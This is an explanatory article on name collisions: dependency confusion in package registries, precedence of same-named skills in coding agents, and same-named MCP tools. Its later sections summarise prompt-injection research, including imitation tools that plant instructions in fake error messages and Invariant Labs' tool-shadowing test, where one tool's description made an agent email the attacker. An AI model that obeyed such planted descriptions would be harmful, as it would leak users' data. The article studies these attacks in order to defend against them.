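Brabban tested forwarding with GitLab as the only index. Pip installed his private package and a public library, `requests`, from the right places, and he recommends this arrangement. The entry in GitLab's issue tracker is a request to turn forwarding off by default because of its "dangerous side effects". GitLab forwards only requests for packages it doesn't have, so a package in the private registry is safe. But if Acme deletes `acme-billing` or never uploads it, GitLab forwards the request to PyPI, where an outsider may own the name.

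A private registry can also block chosen names from public sources. A participant in *Dependency notation including the index URL* pointed out that this fails if a user has configured any second index, because pip will "unmask" the blocked package by finding it there.

Some installers let users assign each package to a source. NuGet, the package manager for Microsoft's .NET platform, gained source mapping in 2022. Users can specify in a settings file, for example, that names beginning with `Acme.` come only from the private registry. NuGet then ignores any public package with a matching name, even if its version number is higher. Pipenv, a Python tool, also ties packages to particular indexes. According to Pipenv's *Package Indexes*, its developers deprecated searching several indexes for unassigned packages, for security reasons. These rules are precise, but users have to write them. Stufft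 objected that each user would have to solve the same problem again, and that those least able to do so would stay unprotected.

Ranking the registries takes less work. Composer, PHP's package manager, faces the same attack, as Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains. Since version 2, Composer by default searches a project's own repositories before the public one, and once it finds a package, it ignores copies in lower-ranked repositories. If Acme's repository offers `acme-billing` 1.5, Composer won't consider 9.0 from the public registry, even if a program asks for version 2 or later.

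By default, uv follows nearly the same rule. It always puts the default index, normally PyPI, last, wherever the user lists it. But until 2025, if a login to the private index failed, uv moved on to the next index and could install the public copy. It now stops when a login fails. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, uv still moves on when an index responds with "not found", and users can't change this. The protection therefore covers only names that the private index returns.

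Stufft had rejected ranking indexes as the general answer for pip in 2023. Python's developers had spent more than 15 years teaching users that the order of indexes didn't matter. Ranking also applies to whole indexes, so a user who puts PyTorch's index first to get `torch` also gets any other package it offers from there instead of from PyPI. If a high-ranked index later adds a package with the same name as an unrelated one on PyPI, the installer switches to the new package without warning. In uv, a user can avoid this by marking an index as "explicit", so that it supplies only the packages assigned to it.

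### PEP 708

Stufft wanted pip to be safe without any work by ordinary users. Under his proposal, pip would stop with an error if it found a name on more than one remote index, unless it had evidence that the copies belonged to the same project. As evidence, the operator of an index such as piwheels could declare that its copy "tracks" a particular project on PyPI, or a project's owner could list all the places where it publishes. Pip would accept the owner's list only if every index involved gave the same list. A user could also avoid the error by naming the permitted indexes for a package.

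In the Acme example, neither index would list the other's `acme-billing` as the same project, so pip would refuse to install it. Acme would be safe, but an outsider could still stop its builds by registering the name. Stufft therefore advised some projects to claim their names on other indexes in advance, and wanted installers to let users choose a source explicitly.

Python's packaging community accepted the proposal provisionally in 2023, on condition that PyPI, at least one other index and pip all implement it. Only PyPI did. In *Proposal* (April 2026), Moore, who was responsible for the decision, suggested giving up on it. A PyPI administrator then counted how projects had used the new field for listing other locations. Of 880 entries, 813 pointed to the project's source code and only 13 to an index. One user had made seven of those 13, and most of the other six were broken links.

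Hardly any index published the information specified in PEP 708 and no installer read it, so neither index operators nor installer developers had much reason to start. One participant considered adding support to an index run by the chip maker NVIDIA to break the deadlock. Moore replied that he didn't like the idea that only the threat of rejection had prompted people to act, and he formally rejected the proposal soon afterwards. He argued that its existence had held back other work, because developers could always ask why a tool didn't simply implement it. He hoped that ranked indexes, which he said were planned for pip, would do better. Another participant answered that Stufft's objections to ranking still held.

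### Lock files, hashes and delays

A lock file can also record each package's hash, a form of pinning that ties later installations to exactly the same files. If Acme has recorded the hash of its own `acme-billing` 1.5, pip discards the outsider's file before it compares version numbers, whichever registries it searches.

A hash protects against the public copy only if it was recorded from the intended package. If a tool creates the lock file while pip prefers the public copy, it records the hash of the malicious package, and later installations repeat the mistake. Brabban calls lock files temporary protection because the next unsafe update can bring in the public copy. Stufft also pointed out that hashes are optional, take work to maintain and are awkward to apply to packages that pip needs only to build another package.

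Python's tools are making lock files easier to use. Pip 26.1 added experimental support for installing from `pylock.toml`, a standard lock file, according to the *Announcement* by PyPA, the group that maintains pip. The same release lets users exclude packages uploaded within a chosen number of days. Pip 26.2 extended that limit to installations from the new lock files, according to its own *Announcement*.

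A delay gives other people time to find a malicious package first. If the false `torchtriton` went up on 25 December, when PyTorch's warning period begins, a seven-day delay would have kept it out until after its discovery. But people outside a company may not notice a package aimed at one of its internal names. The installer also needs each file's upload time, which PyTorch's own index did not publish as of April 2026.

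McCann, of the software company Mashin, objects that existing defences depend on settings and fail silently if those are wrong or missing. He proposes that every registry sign the packages it distributes. Users would record which registry's key is valid for which names, and the installer would reject any package without the right signature. None of the eight package systems he compared, including npm, PyPI and NuGet, had all of these features. Under his scheme, each package would carry evidence of its source, which today's installers generally lack. But users would still have to record the right keys, so the scheme would reduce the dependence on settings without ending it.

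### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent research confirms that attackers still publish packages under companies' private names. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) examined a data set with 525 npm packages whose names contain a scope, and a manual check of a sample confirmed several dependency confusion attacks. These included `@ibm-ptc/greet-me`, aimed at IBM, and `@swiggy-private/analytics`, aimed at the delivery company Swiggy. Both names show that a scope that looks private gives no protection unless the company controls it on the public registry. Not all 525 packages are attacks, and finding a malicious package doesn't show that its target installed it, so the research doesn't establish how often installers choose these packages.

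An incident from May 2026 illustrates McCann's point about settings, although it did not involve a name collision. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) recounts that a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for building software, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its publication. The project had set a seven-day delay on installing new releases, which should have blocked the package. But it had also fixed its installer, pnpm, at a version too old to support the setting, so pnpm ignored the delay. Credentials stolen through the package contributed to the release of a malicious Nx editor extension a week later.

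## Which skill an agent loads when two share a name

Coding agents usually find skills in folders on the machine where they run. When two skills share a name, most agents choose between them by folder, not version number. One folder may belong to the agent's maker, another to the user's employer, and others to the user or the project's author. The folder order therefore also ranks the people who can change what the agent does. This order varies between products, so the same two files can give different results in different agents.

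### How a skill reaches the model

Most agents that run locally look for skills in at least the project and the user's home folder, according to Agent Skills. In each place, an agent may read both its own folder, such as `.gemini/skills`, and `.agents/skills`, which many products share. Other agents can therefore find a skill saved in the shared folder for one agent, and they may rank it differently.

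The agent adds each skill it finds to a table that holds one entry per name. Agent Skills recommends skipping any `SKILL.md` file that has no description or that the agent can't parse, so a damaged copy can't displace a working one. Claude Code, however, still loads a skill under its folder name when it can't parse the fields at the top of the file, so a damaged copy can take over a name.

The catalogue the model receives takes about 50 to 100 tokens per skill (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Agent Skills recommends keeping the body of `SKILL.md`, which loads only when the skill is used, under 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference files load later, if the instructions call for them.

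Agents deliver a skill's body to the model in one of two ways. Some provide a special tool that takes a skill's name and returns the text, so the table determines which file the model gets. Others list each skill's path and let the model open the file with its ordinary file-reading tool. A model that can read files can also open a same-named copy that the agent did not select, and Yan and colleagues saw models do this in some of their Claude Code runs.

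The catalogue has limited space. Claude Code cuts off each skill's description at 1,536 characters. Codex limits the whole catalogue to about 2% of the model's context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), or to 8,000 characters if the window's size is unknown. If a user has many skills, Codex shortens the descriptions first, then may leave some skills out and show a warning, according to OpenAI. When the model must choose between two Codex skills with the same name, shorter descriptions give it less information to tell them apart.

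The candidates can also change during a session. Claude Code loads skills from subfolders of its starting folder only after the model reads or edits a file there. An invoked skill's text stays in the conversation, and Claude Code doesn't reread the file on later turns. If a new copy takes over the name, the model keeps following the old instructions until it or the user invokes the skill again.

Products also differ on what counts as the same name. The Agent Skills format requires the name inside `SKILL.md` to match the folder name, but its guidance says agents should load mismatched skills with only a warning. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, compares the names inside the files. Claude Code applies its order of precedence to folder names, and a name inside the file can add a command only if no other command already uses that name. To replace `/deploy` with a project skill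 in Claude Code, a user must name the skill's folder `deploy`. In Copilot CLI, the folder can have any name as long as the name in `SKILL.md` is `deploy`.

### The order in each product

The table gives the order of precedence in each product's documentation: Anthropic's for Claude Code, OpenClaw's *Skills*, Gemini CLI's *Managing Agent Skills*, GitHub's for Copilot CLI, and OpenAI's for Codex. OpenClaw is an agent that people can run on their own machines and message through chat channels. Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line.

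| Product | Order of precedence, highest first | Place of bundled skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Organisation, personal, project, bundled | Last |
| OpenClaw | Workspace `skills` folder, workspace `.agents/skills` folder, personal, shared by all agents on the machine, written by the agent, bundled, extra folders and plugins | Sixth of seven |
| Gemini CLI | Project, personal, extensions, bundled | Last |
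| Copilot CLI | Project, parent folders, personal, plugins, custom folders, bundled | Last |
| Codex | None; both copies can appear in the list | Alongside the others |

Agent Skills tells developers that project skills override personal ones, and calls this "the universal convention across existing implementations". Yan and colleagues noticed that not all implementations follow it. OpenClaw, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI do when the project is the agent's own workspace. Codex has no precedence order. In Claude Code, where Anthropic introduced skills before opening the format to other products, personal skills override project ones. If a team adds a skill to its repository, colleagues who use Gemini CLI will get it, but a colleague with a personal skill of the same name in Claude Code will get the personal one.

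The products differ less in how they treat bundled skills. In all four that rank their folders, either a project copy or a personal copy can replace the skill that shipped with the product, so the copy that the product's maker vetted ranks near the bottom.

The agents also differ in how they treat plugins. According to GitHub's list of commands, Copilot CLI lets skills from any other source, including plugins, override built-in skills. Gemini CLI likewise ranks its extensions above built-in skills. OpenClaw ranks plugins below bundled skills, and Claude Code gives plugin skills separate names. Because one plugin can contain several skills, someone who installs a plugin in Copilot CLI for one of them may unintentionally replace a built-in skill with another.

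In GitHub's Copilot CLI, the built-in tools and agents "cannot be overridden by user-defined components". These agents are helpers with their own instructions that the main agent can give tasks to, and one of them is called `code-review`. Claude Code has a `code-review` that does much the same job, but a project can replace it because it is a bundled skill rather than an agent.

These orders can change. In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Skills* listed the workspace, the machine's shared folder, bundled skills and extra folders, in that order of precedence. OpenClaw has since added levels, including a personal `.agents/skills` folder that outranks the shared one. An override in the shared folder could therefore lose to a skill from another product.

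GitHub's documentation also contradicts itself on custom agents. The plugin reference puts the user's own folder first, while the page on the configuration directory gives precedence to the project. The two pages agree on skills, and GitHub states on the second that the project's copy takes precedence over a personal one. Anyone who depends on a particular order would do well to test it in the version they run.

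### Two skills called "deploy"

Suppose a developer has a personal skill called `deploy`, which runs the tests and asks her to confirm before it releases anything. She opens a project that contains another skill called `deploy`, which releases the code immediately. Both skills are in folders that the product reads, and her employer hasn't supplied a `deploy` skill. She asks the agent to use `deploy`.

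If a developer has a personal skill named `deploy` and her project has one with the same name, Claude Code loads her personal copy on her machine. If an administrator installs a `deploy` skill for the whole organisation, that one takes precedence over both.

The result changes if she starts the same work in a cloud session, which runs on a remote machine and doesn't read the personal skills folder on her computer. The session does read skills from the repository, so it runs the project's lower-ranked copy, just as an installer that can't reach a private registry uses a lower-ranked copy of a package. She can make her own skill available in the cloud session by enabling it in her claude.ai account, but the project's copy keeps the short name `/deploy`, and hers runs only as `/anthropic-skills:deploy`.

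In **Gemini CLI**, the project's copy takes precedence, so anyone who can add files to the project can override a user's skill. But Gemini CLI asks the user for permission each time the model activates a skill. According to its *Agent Skills* page, the prompt shows the skill's name, its purpose and the folder that the agent will be able to read. Both copies have the same name and may have the same purpose, so the folder may be the user's only clue that the skill isn't her own.

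**Copilot CLI** also runs the project's copy. When a repository has skills at several levels, a copy in the developer's working folder takes precedence over one in a parent folder. The team that owns a subfolder can therefore replace a skill that the repository's owners put at the top level.

Each OpenClaw agent has one configured workspace. If that workspace is the project folder, the project's copy of the skill runs. If the workspace is elsewhere and a session works in the project folder, OpenClaw also loads the project's skills but ranks them below everything the agent already has, so the developer's personal copy runs and the project can't override it.

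OpenClaw's install command puts new skills in the configured workspace by default, which has the highest precedence. If a user installs a skill called `deploy` from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, it takes precedence over a personal skill with the same name. The documentation warns users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code" and read them before enabling them, yet the default location also gives these skills precedence over any bundled skill with the same name.

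Codex can list both skills. The developer can pick one from the menu, but if she describes the task in her own words instead, the model chooses. Its input includes each skill's description and file path. The path is some evidence of where the skill came from, but OpenAI doesn't give a rule for using it.

In this example the personal copy is the safer one, which makes Claude Code's order look better. It would look worse if the team had reviewed the project's `deploy` and the personal copy were an old experiment the developer had forgotten. The developer who asked for a project's self-improvement skill and got a personal fork was in that position. People can review a skill at any level, so no fixed order always puts the reviewed copy first.

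Groups who share one OpenClaw installation can keep skills in a library that needs no order of precedence. Each skill in the library has a permanent identifier, and each saved version has a hash computed from all its files. Users pick a skill from a list instead of relying on its name, so two people can both call a skill `deploy` without one replacing the other. A session keeps the identifiers and versions it starts with until someone deliberately changes them, which is a form of pinning. OpenClaw still ranks skills in ordinary folders by level.

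### The names that Claude Code protects

Claude Code lets a project or personal skill replace a bundled skill of the same name, but it has several partial protections against other kinds of replacement. The most general is the plugin prefix. If a plugin called `acme` contains a skill called `deploy`, its command is `/acme:deploy`, and the developer's own `/deploy` still works. But if the plugin's author also sets a name in `SKILL.md`, users can type that name without the prefix, provided no other command uses it. If that name is `deploy`, a user who deletes her own `deploy` skill and keeps typing `/deploy` could run the plugin's skill instead.

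Claude Code also uses folder names as prefixes. In a repository with a `deploy` skill at the top and another under `apps/web`, `/deploy` runs the top one and `/apps/web:deploy` runs the other. When the model chooses, Claude Code lists both copies and instructs it to use the one whose folder holds the files it is working on. A developer who types `/deploy` while working in `apps/web` may still get that folder's instructions, which is probably what she wants. Skills in a folder added from outside the project keep their short names unless they clash with one already loaded. For example, a clashing `verify` skill from a folder called `cli` becomes `/cli:verify`.

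The name `anthropic-skills` is reserved for skills that Claude Code downloads from the user's claude.ai account. Claude Code does not load a skill folder with that name, or with a name beginning `anthropic-skills:`, and shows a notice instead. It does load a plugin called `anthropic-skills`, but if the plugin and the account both supply a skill with the same name, the account's copy runs.

The reserved prefix indicates how a skill arrived, but its wording could mislead users about who wrote the skill. The downloaded skills include Anthropic's own, such as `pdf` and `xlsx`, and any that the user wrote or the user's organisation supplied. Anthropic's only connection to `/anthropic-skills:deploy` may be that the skill passed through its website. Anthropic also wrote the bundled skills, but these have no reserved prefix.

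Some bundled skills have an alias that can't be taken over. If a project contains a `code-review` skill, `/code-review` runs the project's copy, but the alias `/review` never does. Similarly, in a local terminal session, a project skill called `usage` replaces the built-in `/usage` command, but the command's alias, `/cost`, still runs the original. Users can run the vetted copy through an alias only if they know the alias exists, and they need some reason to suspect that the ordinary name has been taken over.

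Two names can also look the same on screen while containing different characters. When Claude Code compares the name of a skill from a claude.ai account with other names, it ignores capitalization, spacing and invisible characters, and it treats variants such as full-width letters as ordinary ones. An account skill called `Commit` therefore matches a local `commit`, and `/commit` still runs the local skill. Claude Code also does not load a non-plugin skill if its folder name contains certain characters, including zero-width spaces and characters that reverse text direction.

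These checks don't cover letters from other alphabets that resemble Latin ones. A name that differs only by such a letter counts as a different name, so both skills load. Each name still leads to its own file, so this isn't shadowing, but a person reading the menu may pick the wrong skill. Claude Code addresses this by labeling the skills that came from the account, which helps only if the person notices the label.

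### Whether the local copy should take precedence

The main argument for loading local copies first is that people need to adapt skills. OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026 gives the example of patching a bundled skill, or keeping it at a particular version, without changing the bundled copy. Without overrides, the user would have to edit the installed files, which the next update might overwrite, or maintain a separate version of the whole product. The user can also restore the original skill by deleting the local copy.

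A second reason, specific to projects, is that maintainers usually know best how to test and release their project. A skill in the repository gives everyone who works in it the same procedure. If personal copies take precedence, two developers can type the same command in the same repository and get different results. The maintainers can't find the cause in the repository, because the personal copy is in a home folder on someone else's machine.

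Even when everyone involved is honest, a local copy that overrides a bundled skill doesn't receive the fixes the product's maker makes to the original. The agent keeps using the older text until someone compares the two, and nobody has an obvious reason to do that while the command still works.

The strongest objection to ranking a project's skills above the user's own and the bundled ones is that the project's author can then change what familiar commands do on the machine of anyone who opens the folder with an agent. Developers often clone a stranger's repository to find out whether it is any good, before they have read much of it. Having the current directory in PATH caused the same problem, except that here the planted file contains instructions for a model and may contain no program at all.

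A skill can also grant permissions. In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field lists tools that the model may use without asking during the turn in which someone invokes the skill. A project skill that replaces a bundled one can therefore bring broader permissions than the user expects from that name, unless an organisation has made Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills. Anthropic states that the field takes effect even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never marked as trusted, and advises reviewing the field in a repository's skills before running Claude Code there.

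The trust check that Agent Skills suggests would protect a developer who clones a repository just to look at it, but not one who trusts the folder to work in it. If the agent asks for trust only once, a developer's approval also covers skills added to the project later.

Gemini CLI avoids that last weakness by prompting the user at each activation, including after the project has changed. But the user is asked whether the agent may use a particular skill, not which of two copies it should load. A developer who wants to deploy will naturally approve `deploy`. To answer well, she would need to know that another copy exists and which folder holds the one she trusts.

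A trust check controls whether project skills load, but an agent can also load them without letting them take names already in use. OpenClaw does this when a session works outside the agent's own workspace. Claude Code prevents project skills from taking the names of organisation and personal skills, but not of bundled ones. Protecting bundled names too would stop a cloned repository from changing what `/code-review` does. However, a project could no longer adapt a bundled skill and keep the skill's name. Its maintainers would have to persuade people to use a new name.

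## Tools with the same name on different servers

An agent can rank skills by folder because each folder has an owner. But many of its tools come from MCP servers, and the protocol doesn't rank one server above another. If two servers offer tools with the same name, the agent's developer has to decide which one the name refers to. Confusing two tools can also do more direct harm than confusing two skills, because it can send a user's data to another company's server.

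### Merging the lists

Suppose a user connects her agent to her company's mail server, which she labels `workmail`, and to a newsletter service, which she labels `newsletter`. Both offer a tool called `send_email`. The company's tool emails one person, and the newsletter's tool emails every subscriber.

An agent communicates with MCP servers through its client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification dated 28 July 2026, describes the exchange. The client sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a name, a description and a definition of the expected inputs for each of its tools. The client merges these lists and gives them to the model. To use a tool, the model writes its name and the arguments, such as a recipient and a message. The client finds the server that the name belongs to and sends it a `tools/call` request with the name and arguments.

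The tool name in a request doesn't identify a server. For example, a sample request in Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the new specification, calls a tool named `search`. Only the client's records connect that name to a server. If those records are wrong, the wrong server receives a valid request, and nothing in the request shows that the user wanted a different server.

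If the client keeps one entry per name, as many agents do for skills, one `send_email` replaces the other and every call goes to the same server. Codex can show the model two skills with the same name, but a client can't do this with tools. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference* reports that model providers reject any request that lists two tools with the same name. Requests from the agent in the code editor Zed failed if two MCP servers used an identical tool name, according to Fenner's *agent*, a note on a change to Zed's code.

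A collision can also appear after setup. A server may change its list of tools at any time, and the client then fetches the new list. The list may also depend on the user's permissions, so one user may have a collision while a colleague who connects the same servers does not.

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers from two public catalogues and found that 775 of their 12,643 tools, about 6%, shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers. Nine tools were called `send_message` and eight were called `execute_command`. Most servers had four tools or fewer, so a user who connects only two or three servers may never have a collision.

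The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommended that each server give its tools unique names. The July 2026 version keeps that advice and adds that clients merging tools from several servers should distinguish duplicate names, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each one. A client can ignore this recommendation and still follow the protocol. Microsoft Research had asked for formal namespaces in MCP itself, which would have removed the need for each client to invent its own.

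### Prefix, rename or refuse

The table shows how five clients and frameworks handle the two `send_email` tools. The entries for Claude Code and the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, come from Microsoft Research. The Zed entry comes from a later change to its code, also titled *agent*. The entries for Spring's and Pydantic's toolkits come from their documentation, *Class DefaultMcpToolNamePrefixGenerator* and *Prefix Tools*.

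| Client or framework | Treatment of duplicates | What the plain name `send_email` leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Puts the server's name in front of each tool's name | Neither server's tool |
| Zed | Adds the server's identifier to clashing MCP tools and leaves out any that still clash | A built-in tool, if one has that name |
| Spring AI | Keeps the first name and changes the second to `alt_1_send_email` | Whichever tool the program registered first |
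| Pydantic AI | Lets the developer add a prefix | Depends on the prefixes the developer has set |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Stops with an error | Nothing |

Claude Code's prefixes follow the new advice in the specification. The model receives `mcp__workmail__send_email` and `mcp__newsletter__send_email`, and each name identifies one server. But the longer names can exceed an API's limit. Drupal, software for building websites, has a bug report about a tool whose name grew from 52 characters to 69 when Claude Code added its prefix. The model's API accepted at most 64, so the request failed. MCP itself allows up to 128.

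Zed shortens tool names to 64 characters, which could make two long names identical again, and then leaves out any tools whose names still clash. Its built-in tools always keep their original names, so no server can take them over. Most coding agents give bundled skills much less protection.

Spring AI keeps both tools available and gives the plain name to whichever is registered first. If that is the newsletter service's tool, `send_email` sends a message to every subscriber, and the company's tool is renamed `alt_1_send_email`. The new name prevents an error but doesn't show who owns the tool.

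In Pydantic AI, the developer has to anticipate name clashes. The documentation describes a setting called `tool_prefix`, which adds a chosen prefix to the name of every tool from one server. A developer who knows that two servers share tool names can use it to distinguish them, but a server may add a tool with a clashing name later.

The OpenAI Agents SDK refuses to continue when two servers offer tools with the same name, which prevents one tool from silently replacing the other. In *feat(mcp)*, a proposed change to the SDK, hashwnath describes such clashes as a common obstacle for agents that use several servers, because server developers independently choose names such as `run` and `search`. The proposal, which was still open in April 2026, would let developers turn on server prefixes for tool names. As with Go's command lookup, the drawback of refusing is that a single addition, here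 a new tool on one server, can stop an agent that worked before.

By default, none of these five replaces one server's tool with another server's tool of the same name. FastMCP does replace duplicates by default when a developer registers them on a single server.

A server's author can also add the prefix. GitLab's *Allow MCP tool prefixing* proposes this option because some clients reject duplicate names or make users set an alias for every clashing tool. It would also help people who connect two GitLab installations to one agent, since both offer the same tools. Prefixes prevent accidental clashes, but a hostile server's author could choose GitLab's prefix too.

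The source of the prefix therefore matters. Each MCP server reports its own name, but according to the specification, clients should not rely on it to distinguish tools, because two servers may report the same one. A label the user chose, such as `workmail`, is safer if the client ensures that no other server has it. Even then, hashwnath notes that two different server names can become the same prefix once the software converts them to permitted characters.

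Some users connect their agent to a proxy, a program that gathers tools from several servers and presents them as one server's list. The proxy has to resolve any name collisions. Any prefix the agent adds identifies only the proxy, so the user can't tell from it which company will receive the message.

### How models choose between similar names

A prefix ensures that the call reaches the server the model chose, but the model still has to choose between the two `send_email` tools. A user is more likely to write "send Dana the report" than to name a tool, so the model compares the tools' full names and descriptions. Each server's operator wrote the description of its tool.

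In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models resist malicious MCP tools. They collected 304 working tools from 25 servers and wrote 65 tasks that required them, such as finding national parks in California. They altered the tools to make 405 malicious ones, then combined these with the tasks and six harmful goals to produce 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. The agents ran real tools, and for most goals the researchers checked whether the harm had occurred, for example whether a phone number in a file had changed.

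Zhang and colleagues use "name collision" for a similar name, not an identical one. Their malicious tool has the genuine tool's name with `_v1` at the end, so both can appear in the model's list and no precedence rule applies. They tested this only together with a "false error", a fake error message from the malicious tool that contains a harmful instruction. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the imitation and then follows the instruction.

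The table compares this attack with the false error alone, when the model had no genuine tool to choose. The last column, from the test with similar names, shows how often the model called the genuine tools its task required.

| Model | False error alone succeeded | Similar name with false error succeeded | Model called the required genuine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 66.55% | 35.00% | 45.00% |
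| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.05% | 17.50% | 13.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.21% | 16.25% | 57.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.02% | 15.00% | 31.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.90% | 15.00% | 90.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.92% | 15.00% | 80.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 13.75% | 93.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.02% | 12.50% | 41.25% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.86% | 6.25% | 27.50% |
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 0.00% | 90.00% |
| Average | 39.21% | 14.62% | 57.00% |

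The average of 14.62% was the lowest of the 12 attack types, which averaged 40.35% overall. But it doesn't measure how often models chose the wrong tool, because a model could call the imitation and then ignore its false error. GPT-5's score of zero is therefore hard to interpret. It almost never obeyed a false error, even when it had no other tool to call, so the attack would have failed whichever tool it chose. The rates rise in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests 80 attempts per model. With zero successes in 80, the true rate could still be nearly 4%.

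The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 are better evidence of which tool the model chose. It acted on the false error in 85% of attempts when it had only the malicious tool, but the attack succeeded in only 14% when the genuine tool was also available. The model also called the required genuine tools in 94% of the tasks. It probably chose the genuine tool over the imitation most of the time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are generally more vulnerable, partly because achieving the harmful goals also requires skill with tools. Attacks that use similar names don't follow that pattern. They succeeded by far most often against Qwen3 8B, one of the two smallest models, and least often against GPT-5.

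Changing the malicious tool's description was more effective than imitating another tool's name. When the researchers added a sentence of praise to the description and kept the false error, the average success rate was 30.38%, about twice the rate for imitating a name. A tool's author can therefore influence the model's choice without copying a name.

All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. Even a model that is better at choosing tools couldn't choose between two with the same name if the client had already discarded one of them.

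### When a description changes the use of another tool

Security researchers also use "tool shadowing" for an attack that doesn't involve duplicate names. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) describes a test of this attack in which Cursor, a coding agent, connected to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained instructions about the email tool. When a user asked Cursor to send an email, it used the trusted tool but sent the message to the attacker, even if the user had specified another recipient.

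A name takeover is a precedence problem because the call goes to the wrong server, and prefixing tool names or refusing duplicates can prevent it. These measures don't stop the kind of attack Invariant Labs tested, in which a hostile tool description caused a call to go to the right server with the wrong recipient. Such a description can refer to any tool in the merged list by whatever name the client has given it. The attacker's tool doesn't have to run, because the model reads its description along with all the others.

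Both attacks are possible because the client merges lists from servers that the user trusts to different degrees. The attacker needs the user to connect one malicious server and doesn't have to change anything on the trusted one. The trusted tool and its description still match what the user approved, so checking them reveals neither attack. An activity log may not reveal them either. After a takeover, a log that records only the name `send_email` looks normal. In Invariant Labs' test, the log showed the trusted tool, and only the call's arguments showed the new recipient.

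The MCP specification advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before sending them to the server. A careful user could then notice the wrong recipient if the client displayed the inputs in full. In another of Invariant Labs' tests, Cursor's confirmation window omitted some of the inputs. To expose a name takeover, the window would also have to show which server will receive the call.

Invariant Labs also recommends stricter limits on how data and instructions pass between servers. The simplest way to do this is to connect an unfamiliar server to a separate agent. The new server's tool descriptions then can't affect how the first agent uses the mail server, and its tools can't take over the names of tools the first agent uses. But the user can no longer combine both servers' tools in one task.

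### Checking descriptions for changes

A server can also change a harmless tool description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". The company suggests that clients pin the version of each server and its tools, using a hash to check that a description hasn't changed.

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) tests a related defence based on digital signatures. Each tool's description is signed when the tool is registered, and the system checks the signature with a public key before accepting the description. The check fails if the text has changed since registration. In two additional layers, a second language model looks for manipulative wording and fixed rules block risky patterns.

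They simulated an office assistant with tools for email, documents and calendars, and ran it with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5. The table gives their results against "tool poisoning", in which a malicious tool's description encourages unsafe use of that same tool.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 41.2% | 93.5% | 4.83 s |
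| Signature check | 47.0% | 91.8% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 87.1% | 5.47 s |
| Second language model | 63.6% | 81.2% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 78.4% | 6.45 s |

The signature check alone blocked fewer than six additional attacks in every hundred. A low figure is expected, because a description that was hostile at registration has a valid signature. The check is meant for rug pulls, so its score against tool poisoning probably understates its value. The second language model produced most of the improvement, but it also interfered with legitimate work more than any other layer. With all three layers, the system blocked 21.6% of legitimate uses.

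The researchers also tested the three layers on altered versions of real tool descriptions. These tests included attacks like Invariant Labs', in which one tool's description affects the use of another. The system blocked 78% of those attacks, but 11% of the trials still ended in an unsafe call.

Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out features of real deployments, such as audits and company policies. They also report two different figures for the share of legitimate uses that the signature check blocked, 8.2% in one comparison and 10.3% in another. The ranking of the defences is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

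Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different defence, a classifier trained to look for risky tool use. The classifier reduced the average success rate of their attacks from 40.35% to 28.69%, but it also reduced task completion from 56.50% to 48.91%.

Signing a tool's description doesn't resolve a name collision. If `workmail` and `newsletter` both sign their `send_email` tools, both signatures are valid and the client still needs a rule for choosing between them. The client could record which key is valid for which name, as McCann proposed for package registries. Even that would protect only the description, because a server's operator can change the program behind a tool without changing its description. In several of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, the description looked legitimate and the harmful instructions appeared only in the tool's response.

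## Approvals that check a name instead of the file behind it

An approval, like a signature on a tool's description, covers only what the system recorded when the person gave it. Many agents ask before they run an unfamiliar command, then save the answer. If the agent saves only the command's name, or the directory where it found the program, the approval also covers any other file the name later resolves to. The agent can then run a program the person has never seen without asking again.

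OpenClaw's maintainers published many security advisories in 2026, and several describe a form of this flaw. OpenClaw runs as a gateway, a program that connects the agent to chat channels and controls which commands may run. The operator, the person in charge of the gateway, can pair it with other devices, called nodes, and run commands on them too. Each advisory has a GHSA number from GitHub, and many also have a CVE number. The severity scores use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 on which 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high. The same flaw can get different scores under different versions of CVSS.

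### What an approval records

Suppose an operator approves `jq`, a small program for reading structured data, after checking the copy in `/usr/bin`. The agent could record that decision in several ways.

| What the agent records | What else the approval covers | What leads to a new request |
|---|---|---|
| The name `jq` | Any program called `jq` that the search finds | A different name |
| The name and a trusted directory | Any `jq` that someone puts in that directory | A `jq` in another directory |
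| The full path, `/usr/bin/jq` | Any later contents of that file | A `jq` at another path |
| The full path and a hash of the file | Changes to other files that the program loads | Any change to the file, including an update |

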